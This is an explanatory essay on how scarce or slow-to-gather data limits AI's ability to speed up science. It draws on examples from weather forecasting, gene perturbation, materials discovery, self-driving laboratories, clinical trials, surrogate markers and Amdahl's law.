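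In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found that the leading conventional forecast had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind than GraphCast and the other AI models they tested. The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low for record heat and too high for record cold, and their errors were larger when an event broke the old record by a wider margin.

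Conventional forecasts do better on record-breaking storms because they calculate the weather from laws of physics, which apply to storms of any strength. Training AI models on simulated storms could help, but the models would inherit the simulator's errors. Better measurements also help. ERA5's grid is too coarse to show the strongest winds near a storm's centre, so Google DeepMind added records of nearly 5,000 observed storms for a later cyclone model.

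### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

Biologists can switch a gene on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of other genes changes. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which makes nearly 200 million possible pairs, and the results can differ from one type of cell to another. Laboratories cannot test every combination, so researchers have trained AI models on data from tens of millions of cells, hoping to predict the results.

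Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They used data from an experiment in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs.

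The simple comparison method added the two genes' separate effects. If raising gene A increases the activity of a third gene by 2 units on a logarithmic scale, and raising gene B increases it by 1, the method predicts an increase of 3 for both together. It cannot predict interactions between genes, such as two genes cancelling each other out, yet all seven models had larger errors.

Addition was hard to beat because interactions were rare. The researchers looked at 1,000 genes for each of the 124 pairs and found about 5,000 clear interactions among the 124,000 combinations, or 4%. A model therefore had few examples of addition failing, the cases biologists most need help with.

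In a second test, the models had to predict the effects of changing genes that had not been changed in their training data. None consistently beat simple methods such as predicting the average effect of the genes in that data. The researchers then gave a simple linear model information about genes from different sources. Information learned from huge atlases of undisturbed cells helped only slightly, while information from experiments that had changed genes in another type of cell helped more. As with the health service's vitamin records, a relatively small number of interventions was more informative than a vast number of observations.

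In later work, Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025) partly revise this picture. They argue in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that common accuracy scores are misleading. If changing a gene affects only 20 others out of 1,000, a method that predicts no effect specific to that gene will be nearly right about the remaining 980. On scores that give more weight to the genes that respond, deep-learning models beat methods such as predicting the average. This criticism of the second test is fair, but it applies less clearly to the first, where the additive method is far from uninformative because it uses real measurements of both genes.

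More experiments of the right kind may also help. Adduri, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting cellular responses to perturbation across diverse contexts with State*, trained a model on more than 100 million cells that researchers had disturbed with drugs or genetic changes. The model was over 30% better than earlier methods at telling apart the effects of different changes in large datasets. However, its main task was to predict how a known change would affect a new type of cell, which is somewhat easier than predicting the effect of a change nobody had tried.

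### Whether data alone can produce new materials

Materials science has no archive comparable to the Protein Data Bank, and building one would be difficult. The blog post *the alphafold moment for materials is not any time soon* points out that biologists can describe a protein at four levels, from its sequence to the way several chains fit together. The behaviour of a material can depend on anything from the forces between neighbouring atoms to cracks a centimetre long, a range of eight orders of magnitude in length. Researchers have not agreed on how to describe a piece of material to a model, so they don't know exactly what an archive should record.

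New data are also slow to produce. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, give the example of solid electrolytes, which could make batteries safer by replacing the liquid that carries charge. A quantum-mechanical calculation of whether a candidate is stable takes hours and gives only indirect evidence. Trying to make the material can take months, and someone must then interpret the result. A candidate that conducts well may still react with the electrodes or be impossible to manufacture in bulk.

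In *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, Smit and Garcia (2026) conclude that the approach behind AI's success with images and language will not work for materials discovery. They argue that data are too scarce and synthesis too complicated for AI to turn predictions into real materials without deep chemical insight.

A more optimistic approach is to generate abundant data on basic properties and apply what models learn from them where data are scarce. All materials consist of electrons and atomic nuclei that obey the same laws, and computers can run enormous numbers of calculations of their behaviour. Open Molecules 2025, a public dataset, contains more than 100 million such calculations, whereas Minami and colleagues had real measurements of thermal conductivity for 39 polymers. Dale, Kazeev and colleagues (2025), in *AI4X Roadmap*, call for models of electrons and atoms that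 carry over from one material to another, and for research that connects simulations to experiments.

*Transfer learning from first-principles calculations to experiments with chemistry-informed domain transformation* (2025) used calculations to predict how well catalysts speed up a reaction that turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. These calculations describe idealised surfaces and energies, while laboratory experiments measure how fast the reaction runs on a real powder. The researchers therefore used known chemistry to convert the calculated values into something comparable with the measurements. The model then became accurate with fewer than ten laboratory results. The abundant calculated data clearly helped, but the researchers needed chemical insight to use them.

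Dale and colleagues also accept much of the criticism. They want AI systems that design materials to account for whether the materials can be made, and not to work only with idealised crystals. Computed databases mostly describe such crystals, in which every atom has a fixed place, but in many real materials two elements share the same set of positions at random. A model trained on idealised crystals may represent one of these materials as an ordered crystal and propose it as a new compound, although chemists have known the real material for decades.

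Scarce data can also discourage researchers from using AI on a problem. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as others, but that AI adoption narrows the range of topics scientists study by 4.6%. Part of the difference in output may exist because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner. But it makes sense that people with a powerful tool choose problems that suit it, and AI usually suits problems with plenty of data.

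### How far better learning can replace more data

A better learner needs fewer examples, so progress in AI could partly make up for scarce measurements. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Hollmann, Müller and colleagues tested this on small tables of data, such as blood results for a few hundred patients. They trained a model, TabPFN, on millions of artificial tables, each generated from an invented system of causes and effects. On real tables with up to 10,000 rows, it beat earlier methods and needed only about half as much data to match the best of them. The artificial tables gave the model a good prior about which kinds of pattern to expect, even though they contained no facts about patients.

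Human learning suggests that much larger gains are possible. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person has heard or read about 200 million words by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The ratio, between 100,000 and a million, somewhat exaggerates the difference in learning ability, since no adult has learned as much law, chemistry and Portuguese as these models have. But Patel points out that an educated person also needs far fewer examples than an AI system to learn a single new skill, such as driving.

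Building bigger models would close only a little of this gap. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that a language model's prediction error, or loss, roughly follows the formula

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the part of the error that no model could remove, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. The researchers estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

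Suppose a developer has split a computing budget between size and data in the best way. The term for size is then β/α times as large as the term for data. An infinitely large model would have no error from size, so the error from data could grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without making the total worse. The amount of data could therefore fall by a factor of

(1 + 0.28 / 0.34)^(1 / 0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must learn differently from current models. That seems right, but the calculation applies only to larger models of the same kind. A new training method could change the constants, and AI systems now help look for one.

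OpenAI's models have improved unusually quickly this year. The company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that their loss on its own code, which was excluded from training, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 of the models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

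This is strong evidence that the models are getting better, but weak evidence about sample efficiency. Loss can fall because a model learns more from each example, or because its developer used more data, a larger model or more computing power. To separate these causes, someone would have to train old and new kinds of model on the same data. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that two years of ordinary research produced results at the same time, after a period in which OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training.

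Loss also doesn't measure some kinds of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable because OpenAI had trained it to reason. He also mentions the worry that a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may have distorted the loss curve.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text. Programmers write huge amounts of code, and much of it follows conventions that a model has seen thousands of times. A lower loss on code therefore shows that models have become better at learning where examples are plentiful, but not how many measurements they would need to predict the strength of a new alloy.

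According to UA.News, the researcher Xinming Tu found in November that Anthropic's latest Claude models predicted the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than specialised models trained on large sequence databases. General learning ability, or training on a wide range of text, evidently helps with some biological problems.

General models have done less well at predicting whole protein structures. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* gives scores from 0 to 1, where two unrelated structures typically score below 0.2 and a score above 0.5 usually means the overall fold is right. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, GPT-6.2 scored 0.26 and OpenAI's best internal model scored 0.38. These models are improving quickly, but ESMFold2, a specialised model from Biohub, scored 0.93.

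How much a better learner can achieve also depends on what is wrong with the data. If there are simply too few examples, it can learn more from each one, as TabPFN did. Bias is harder to correct. A capable AI system might notice that the shoe shop's tallest customers have implausibly small feet, because it knows about feet from other sources. It is less likely to notice a bias that all its sources share, such as chemists' habit of leaving failed reactions out of their papers. Bisht and colleagues add that experienced researchers know which published methods need adjustments that nobody has written down. An AI system would have to learn these adjustments by asking the researchers or trying the methods itself.

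When a model has no examples of the relevant kind, it has to rely on something those cases share with the ones it has seen. FourCastNet could learn about Atlantic storms from strong Pacific ones because the same physics governs both. But the shared rule a model learns may be wrong. In 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman saw an alloy crystal produce a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Many colleagues refused to believe it for years. Bisht and colleagues think that a model trained on the literature would probably have rejected the pattern too. A better model might have treated it as plausible, or even predicted it, since mathematicians already knew of tilings with five-fold symmetry that never repeat. But someone still had to examine the alloy under a microscope to find out that such crystals exist.

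## How fast missing data can be measured

Suppose a seed company wants to know whether a new winter wheat yields more than the variety farmers already grow. The company can get the missing data by growing both. An AI system could plan the trial in minutes, but the company would still have to wait for the wheat to ripen.

### The steps of a measurement

A new measurement takes several steps, and AI shortens some far more than others.

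| Step | In the wheat trial | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to measure | Pick the varieties, sites and number of plots | Most of the work |
| Getting permission | Apply for approval if the wheat is genetically modified | Draft the application |
| Preparing samples | Multiply the seed and sow it | Plan the work and guide some machines |
| Getting access to equipment | Book fields and a harvester | Make better timetables |
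| Waiting for the process | Let the wheat grow for about ten months | Very little |
| Analysing the results | Compare yields, allowing for differences in soil | Most of the work |

Choosing the right experiments can save years. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes the case of José Penadés, a microbiologist whose team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before the team had published its answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, and the first matched the team's finding that some superbugs take tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species. Starting with that idea would have spared the team many experiments, but it would still have needed some because the other four explanations were also plausible.

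Better choices also waste fewer tests. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist picked three. Neither of Peltz's drugs worked in human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's did. Five drugs are too few to show who chooses better in general.

Getting permission is slow partly for administrative reasons, such as a committee that meets once a month. Other delays give people time to observe what happens. In 2006 doctors in London gave a new antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy volunteers about ten minutes apart. All six had received it by the time the first symptoms appeared, after about an hour, and all ended up in intensive care. Trial teams now usually leave a longer gap between the first people who receive a new drug, and removing that gap would make a trial faster but also remove the warning it provides.

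Access to equipment may get worse as AI improves. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time at research facilities, and Google DeepMind expects queues there to grow as AI agents propose more experiments.

Researchers can sometimes speed up the process they are measuring. For example, they can grow up to six generations of spring wheat a year under lamps lit for 22 hours a day. This helps breeders develop a new variety sooner, but it does not show how much grain the variety will produce in a field during a wet June.

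### More ideas than laboratories can test

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how AI is changing research. They analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, listed more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and surveyed more than 600 scientists. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time into more research.

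Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% of the survey's 637 scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Gamble (2026) adds in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. For many of the others, the bottleneck had presumably moved elsewhere, such as to checking results.

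Checking also uses up some of the time that AI saves. Among scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output. To check a predicted protein function, a biologist may have to make the protein and test it, which takes as long as the experiment itself.

The study came from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech research group. Google sells AI systems, so it has an interest in the result. The participating scientists came from online panels in the United States and Britain, which may have attracted people who use AI a lot.

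The seven hours are also the scientists' own estimate, and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people are probably no better at remembering how long tasks take.

Scientists are more likely to be right about whether their list of untested ideas has grown. But the survey cannot show that AI caused the growth, since a list also gets longer when a laboratory loses staff. The survey also did not assess the quality of the ideas, though Codreanu told Gamble that many are probably worth considering.

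### How a self-driving laboratory chooses its next experiment

A self-driving laboratory could help with such a backlog. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes, the software starts with a model of what is known, chooses an experiment and translates it into instructions for robots. The robots carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the software updates its model before choosing again. King's team built an early example, Adam, which tested hypotheses about the functions of yeast genes.

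To choose an experiment, the software needs some way to compare the options. One common measure is expected information gain, which Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, define as the average reduction in uncertainty that an experiment would bring:

EIG(d) = H(θ) − average of H(θ | y)

Here d is the proposed experiment, θ is what the researcher wants to know, and H(θ) is the present uncertainty about it in bits. H(θ | y) is the uncertainty that would remain after seeing the result y. Because the result isn't known in advance, the software averages the reduction in uncertainty, H(θ) − H(θ | y), over all possible results, weighting each by its predicted probability. This average is the mutual information between the result and θ.

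Suppose a manufacturer wants to know the lowest temperature at which a glue fails, to the nearest degree. It knows that the glue holds at 20 °C and fails at 84 °C, so there are 64 possible answers, from 21 °C to 84 °C. If all are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 64, or 6 bits.

Testing the glue at 21 °C first would give only about 0.12 bits of expected information, because the glue would almost certainly hold. At 52 °C it is equally likely to hold or fail, so the test gives one bit and rules out half of the possible answers. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time finds the answer in six tests, whereas testing every temperature from 21 °C to 83 °C takes 63.

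The saving grows with the number of possible answers. If there were about a million, 20 well-chosen tests would replace a million. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses this kind of search as its standard example of the exponential advantage a learner can gain by choosing its own data.

Real tests are less reliable. If each one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, it could provide at most 0.53 bits, and the manufacturer would need more than 11 tests on average to gain the same six bits.

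The method also depends on a prior, here the belief that a glue that fails at one temperature will fail at every higher one. If this glue also had a weak spot between 30 °C and 33 °C, the six tests could easily miss it, while the full set of 63 would find it. Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge that the approach works only as well as its model matches reality.

Running fewer tests can take longer. The six tests have to happen one after another because each choice of temperature depends on the previous result. If each test takes a week, a manufacturer with 63 ovens could test every temperature at once and finish in one week instead of six. Testing a few temperatures at a time would fall between the two in both time and number of tests.

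| Tests at the same time | Weeks | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 7 | 2 | 14 |
| 63 | 1 | 63 |

With three ovens, each week's tests divide the remaining range into quarters. Choosing tests carefully therefore helps most when tests are expensive or ovens are scarce. When a single test takes a year, it may be better to run many at once, even if most turn out to be unnecessary.

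Most experiments involve more than one variable, and the best plan quickly becomes too hard to compute, so software usually picks the experiment that looks best for the next step. King describes a study of drug combinations that covered 206 drugs and 16 types of cell. The drugs make 21,115 pairs, before counting different doses. The researchers chose tests for the information they would give the model, and could make useful predictions after about 4% of the possible experiments.

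The right choice of experiments also depends on the goal. A manufacturer that only wants the strongest glue should mostly test recipes that look promising, but one that wants to understand how each ingredient affects strength should test recipes it is unsure about, including some that will probably be weak.

### How many experiments adaptive choice saves

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected comparisons between algorithms and other ways of choosing experiments, mostly in materials science. In the median comparison, the algorithm needed one-sixth as many experiments to reach the same performance. The reduction ranged from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 100 and tended to be larger when there were more variables.

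In one study, researchers looked for the toughest design for a small plastic structure. They tested a grid of 600 possible designs, three times each. An algorithm found tougher structures with one-eighteenth as many experiments.

The median probably overstates what laboratories would gain in practice. The studies most often compared their algorithms with choosing experiments at random, which few chemists do. Many also looked up old results in a table instead of running new experiments, and researchers may be less likely to publish a comparison that their algorithm lost.

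Comparisons with people are more mixed. In a problem with only one variable, synthesis temperature, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best value and the algorithm needed ten. Another study compared an algorithm with 50 expert chemists on a reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments because they started with a better idea of which conditions would work. By the fifteenth experiment the algorithm was ahead, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

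### What stops the robots

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes and tests new inorganic materials. Its robots mix powders, bake them and examine the products with X-rays, working roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026). A jammed rack, a spill or an empty container can still stop the work overnight. The system then alerts a graduate student, who can check the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem remotely.

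In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. They later had to correct the paper after outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Making a powder and recording its X-ray pattern had become much faster, but identifying the powder had not sped up as much.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by researchers from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, describes how a language model improved a way of making proteins outside living cells. The system cut the cost per gram by 40% compared with the best previous method and produced 27% more protein per litre. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports that this took more than 36,000 experiments and cautions that AI was not responsible for all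 of the gains.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that repeated experimentation is the bottleneck in much of life science and that autonomous laboratories exist to remove it. This is plausible for reactions that take hours in a small plastic well, but far fewer animal experiments are like that. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automation is mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and is much harder with animals.

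Automated laboratories also have to work out why an experiment failed. If a cake does not rise, the recipe may be bad, or somebody may have forgotten to turn on the oven. A program that gives the same low score in both cases will wrongly learn to avoid a good recipe. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) warns that treating equipment failures as poor results misleads the software, while blaming the equipment for every disappointing result discards real information.

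Some faults do not stop the machines. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) gives the example of an incubator's carbon dioxide sensor that slowly drifts out of calibration. Every experiment appears to finish normally, so a laboratory running thousands of them may collect thousands of wrong results before anyone notices.

AI can help catch visible faults, but data on failures are scarce. For *LabRobFail* (2026), researchers simulated more than 20,000 robot runs with deliberate errors and trained a model to recognise what had gone wrong. When the model supervised robots, it increased the share of tasks they completed by 4 to 16 percentage points.

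A lack of shared standards causes further delays. King quotes a yeast protocol in which cells are incubated "with shaking overnight at 30 °C". An experienced biologist will interpret this sensibly, but a robot needs exact settings. "Overnight" could mean 12 hours or 24, and "shaking" could mean 20 times a minute or 400. Different choices can leave the cells in different states. A laboratory with five instruments may also need five pieces of software to connect them, and replacing one instrument can mean rewriting the whole workflow.

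Laboratories also need reference samples, whose properties are already well established. If two laboratories measure the same alloy and disagree, each can test a reference sample to see whose instrument is wrong. Without a suitable sample, they may not be able to combine their data, however many measurements their robots take.

### Waits that more machines do not remove

Whether extra resources speed up measurement depends on the cause of the delay. Buying more robots can shorten a wait for equipment, but cells still need time to divide and reactions still need time to finish.

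Suppose a trial of a new drug needs to record 300 heart attacks among people who each have a 1% chance of having one in any year. It then needs about

300 / 0.01 = 30,000 person-years

If half of a trial's participants take a drug and half take a placebo, 300 heart attacks are enough for about an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a drug that reduces the heart attack rate by 28%. A person-year is one person followed for one year, so the same number of person-years can come from following a few people for a long time or many people for a short time.

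| Participants | Length of trial |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10 years |
| 10,000 | 3 years |
| 30,000 | 1 year |
| 360,000 | 1 month |

Even with 360,000 volunteers, the shortest trial would be useful only for a drug that works at once. A drug that gradually clears fat from the arteries might do nothing in its first month.

A trial can also run out of participants. If only 2,000 people in the world had the disease, collecting 30,000 person-years of data would take 15 years even if every patient joined. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI could make this worse. If it becomes better at matching treatments to small groups of patients, each trial will have fewer suitable people to recruit.

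Learning what happens after ten years takes ten years, however many people participate. A trial that followed a million people with hip implants for one year would show very precisely how often the implants fail in the first year. But if most failures come from wear that builds up over eight or nine years, the trial would show almost nothing about them.

Engineers can simulate part of those ten years in less time. A machine that flexes an implant once a second can complete ten million steps, roughly ten years of walking, in about four months, but without living bone around the implant. Hip implants whose metal surfaces rub against each other wore very little in such tests, but in patients, tiny metal particles damaged the surrounding tissue. In 2010 the manufacturer DePuy recalled one design after about one in eight needed replacing within five years.

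Researchers can sometimes get ten years of data without a ten-year wait by using samples collected in the past. If a hospital froze blood samples in 2010 and tracked the donors' health, researchers can measure a newly discovered protein in the samples today and see whether it predicted who later became ill. An AI system could suggest which proteins to look for and analyse the results in an afternoon. But this works only if somebody stored the blood, and it cannot show how a drug invented this year will affect people by 2036.

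### Early markers and how they have misled

To avoid a long wait, researchers often measure an early marker that they expect to predict the outcome they care about, which doctors call a surrogate endpoint. The amount of HIV in a patient's blood has been a very good marker. Effective drugs lower it within weeks, and patients whose levels stay low live much longer, so regulators could approve new HIV drugs without waiting years to count deaths.

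Other markers have misled doctors badly. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors therefore prescribed encainide or flecainide, which suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared these drugs with a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Over an average of about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

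People with more HDL, the so-called good cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. The drug torcetrapib raised HDL by about 70% and also lowered the harmful kind, but its maker, Pfizer, stopped a trial of 15,000 people in 2006 because more people were dying with the drug than without it.

A marker can reliably track a disease without causing it, so changing the marker may not treat the disease, just as disconnecting a warning light does not cool an overheated engine. Even a drug that acts on a real cause of disease may have a second, harmful effect that the marker does not measure. Torcetrapib, for instance, raised blood pressure.

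AI systems could probably find better markers by combining many measurements, such as scans, blood proteins and heart rhythms. To test such a marker, researchers need trials that recorded both the marker and the eventual outcome, so at least one trial has to run until the outcome is known. Later trials of similar drugs can then be shorter. But the marker may not predict the outcome for a drug that works in a new way, and AI could help to invent many such drugs.

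*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes biomedical tests in general as slow, costly and only partly informative. Using an early marker makes a test faster but often less informative.

### Waiting for a star to explode

Some measurements depend on events that nobody can schedule. On 23 February 1987, detectors in Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union recorded about two dozen neutrinos within 13 seconds. Neutrinos are particles that pass through almost everything, including the Earth. These two dozen came from a star that had collapsed and exploded about 160,000 light years away, in a small neighbouring galaxy.

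The neutrinos supported the theory that a collapsing star releases most of its energy as neutrinos. Physicists have been analysing them for almost 40 years, and they are still the only ones anyone has traced to a particular supernova. With 24 particles, chance alone makes the total uncertain by about 20%, so the data cannot settle many details of the collapse. Computers can simulate thousands of collapsing stars, but physicists have only this one set of neutrinos to compare them with.

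Astronomers estimate that about two stars per century explode this way in our own galaxy. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is

1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 18%

Better detectors would collect far more neutrinos from the next nearby supernova, but they would not make it happen sooner. They could watch more distant stars, but the number of neutrinos that arrive falls with the square of the distance. The Andromeda galaxy is about 15 times as far away as the star that exploded in 1987. A detector 100 times as large as the Japanese one that caught 11 neutrinos from that star would catch only about five from a similar explosion in Andromeda.

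AI can make people less likely to miss a rare event. King notes that AI systems can monitor data continuously and start further observations as soon as something happens. In 1987, neutrinos from a supernova reached Earth a few hours before the star visibly brightened, so an automatic alert for a similar event could give astronomers time to point their telescopes.

But the instruments have to be ready. Physicists had built the Japanese detector to look for decaying protons and finished improving it only weeks before the neutrinos arrived. Its clock would have been easy to set accurately beforehand, but it could have been wrong by up to a minute, so nobody can say exactly how the arrival times there compare with those at the American detector.

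## What data limits imply for the speed of scientific progress

Most research projects combine steps that AI can greatly shorten, such as analysis, with steps that it can hardly shorten, such as waiting for wheat to ripen. The latter largely determine how much faster the whole project becomes.

### The arithmetic of a partly accelerated project

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 60 weeks of reading, planning and analysis and 40 weeks of experiments. If AI makes the reading, planning and analysis 100 times as fast, they take 0.6 weeks, but the experiments still take 40. The project now takes 40.6 weeks, about 2.5 times as fast as before.

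In general, if a share p of the original time becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who used the idea in 1967 to show how little some programs gain from extra processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies it to people working with AI. However fast the reasoning becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 2.5 in this example. Making the reasoning 1,000 times as fast instead of 100 would save only another half week.

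Once the reasoning is fast, shortening the experiments matters much more.

| What changes | Reasoning | Experiments | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 weeks | 40 weeks | 100 weeks | 1 |
| Reasoning becomes 100 times as fast | 0.6 | 40 | 40.6 | 2.5 |
| Experiments also take half as long | 0.6 | 20 | 20.6 | 4.9 |
| Experiments become 25 times as fast instead | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 45 |
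| The same, but with five weeks of waiting that nothing can shorten | 0.6 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 14 |

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) reviewed reports of AI speeding up biomedical work and estimated that future AI could speed up mental tasks by a factor of at most 100 and physical tasks by at most 25. The AI of 2025 offered a speed-up of about two. The eight senior biomedical researchers interviewed for the paper were sceptical that AI would greatly speed up the design and running of experiments.

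Ordinary delays can use up the time that automation saves. In one reviewed case, an automated protein engineering project took six months, partly because of shipping delays, when such projects normally take six to twelve. Its researchers thought the same work could take one or two weeks if everything ran without a pause.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes, not how many results a field produces in a year. Hebenstreit and colleagues give the example of an automated chemistry system that handled 16 samples at a time and completed 688 experiments in eight days. Doing them by hand, at half a day each, would have taken 344 days. The 688 experiments make 43 batches of 16, so each batch took about four and a half hours if they ran one after another around the clock. A single experiment was therefore hardly faster than one done by hand, and nearly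 all the gain came from running 16 at once and working through the night.

People also tend to take on bigger problems when they get better tools. Liang notes that computer scientists call this Gustafson's law. A team that can analyse its data in a day may study 50 varieties of wheat instead of five and finish no sooner.

New instruments can shorten the slow step. The Human Genome Project took 13 years to produce its sequence, but a machine can now sequence a person's genome in about a day. Scientists can also avoid the slow step, as they did when AlphaFold2's predictions made growing crystals of many proteins unnecessary.

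Economists have a way to include such detours. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI research, gives the most research that people and unlimited computing power could produce together as

R = L (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

How much AI can speed up research depends partly on how easily extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others, which is measured by σ. If σ is zero, nothing can replace the slow tasks, and the limit is the same as in Amdahl's law. With AI doing 60% of the tasks, research output can then reach at most 2.5 times what people could do alone. If σ is 0.5, the limit rises to 6.25 times. Something similar should hold when experiments are the slow part, because careful calculation can replace some experiments but not all of them.

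As long as σ stays below one, there is still a limit. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes several economic models with this result, including one by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas. Growth in these models depends heavily on the tasks that improve most slowly.

Amdahl's law can also overestimate the speedup, because it assumes that faster reasoning does not change how long experiments take. If more ideas lengthen the queue for instruments, as the growing backlog of untested hypotheses suggests, each project may wait longer than before.

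### Sorting scientific aims by the data they need

For a proof or a piece of software with a clear specification, p is close to one, so the whole project can speed up almost as much as the reasoning. DeBardeleben describes a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, after giving an internal model about 4,000 open problems. An average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Mathematicians now have to work out which results matter and how they fit together, which takes much longer.

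Scientists usually need measurements to discover laws of nature or develop new technologies. If old data are missing, they can usually take new measurements, so missing data slow them down without stopping them. But they can learn about a particular past event only from the traces that survive.

This suggests that irrecoverable data loss mainly limits knowledge of history, and hardly limits knowledge of general laws or the development of technology. A general law covers many cases, so scientists can usually test it on a new one. Engineers also have more freedom than historians, because several designs may do the same job, while only one account of a past event is correct.

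### When a practical question depends on a lost record

To tell whether a whale population has recovered, conservationists need to know how large it was before whaling. Whaling records suggested that the North Atlantic once held about 20,000 humpbacks. In 2003 the biologists Joe Roman and Stephen Palumbi used the genetic diversity of living whales to estimate that the number was about 240,000. Roughly 10,000 were alive at that time, which was half of the original population by the first estimate and 4% by the second. Later genetic work lowered the figure to about 112,000, with a wide margin of error. Better analysis may narrow the range further, but researchers can no longer count the original population directly.

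Climate policy has a similar problem. In the Paris Agreement, governments said they would try to limit warming to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels, but few places had thermometers before industry began. Scientists therefore usually compare today's temperatures with those of 1850 to 1900. In 2021 the UN's climate panel estimated that the world had warmed by about 0.1 °C between 1750 and that period, with a range of −0.1 to 0.3 °C. At the recent rate of about a quarter of a degree per decade, 0.1 °C is about four years of warming. The missing records create more uncertainty about how close warming is to the target than about the physics, because scientists can still measure how carbon dioxide traps heat.

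Extinction can destroy the only examples of a general mechanism. Australia's gastric-brooding frogs swallowed their eggs and raised their young in their stomachs, which stopped making acid for weeks. Researchers hoped that learning how the stomachs did this would help people with ulcers, but both species died out in the 1980s. Some frozen tissue survives, so geneticists can study the frogs' DNA, but nobody can observe a living frog's stomach as it stops making acid. The loss hurt biologists more than patients, because drug companies found other ways to suppress acid, and omeprazole went on sale in 1988.

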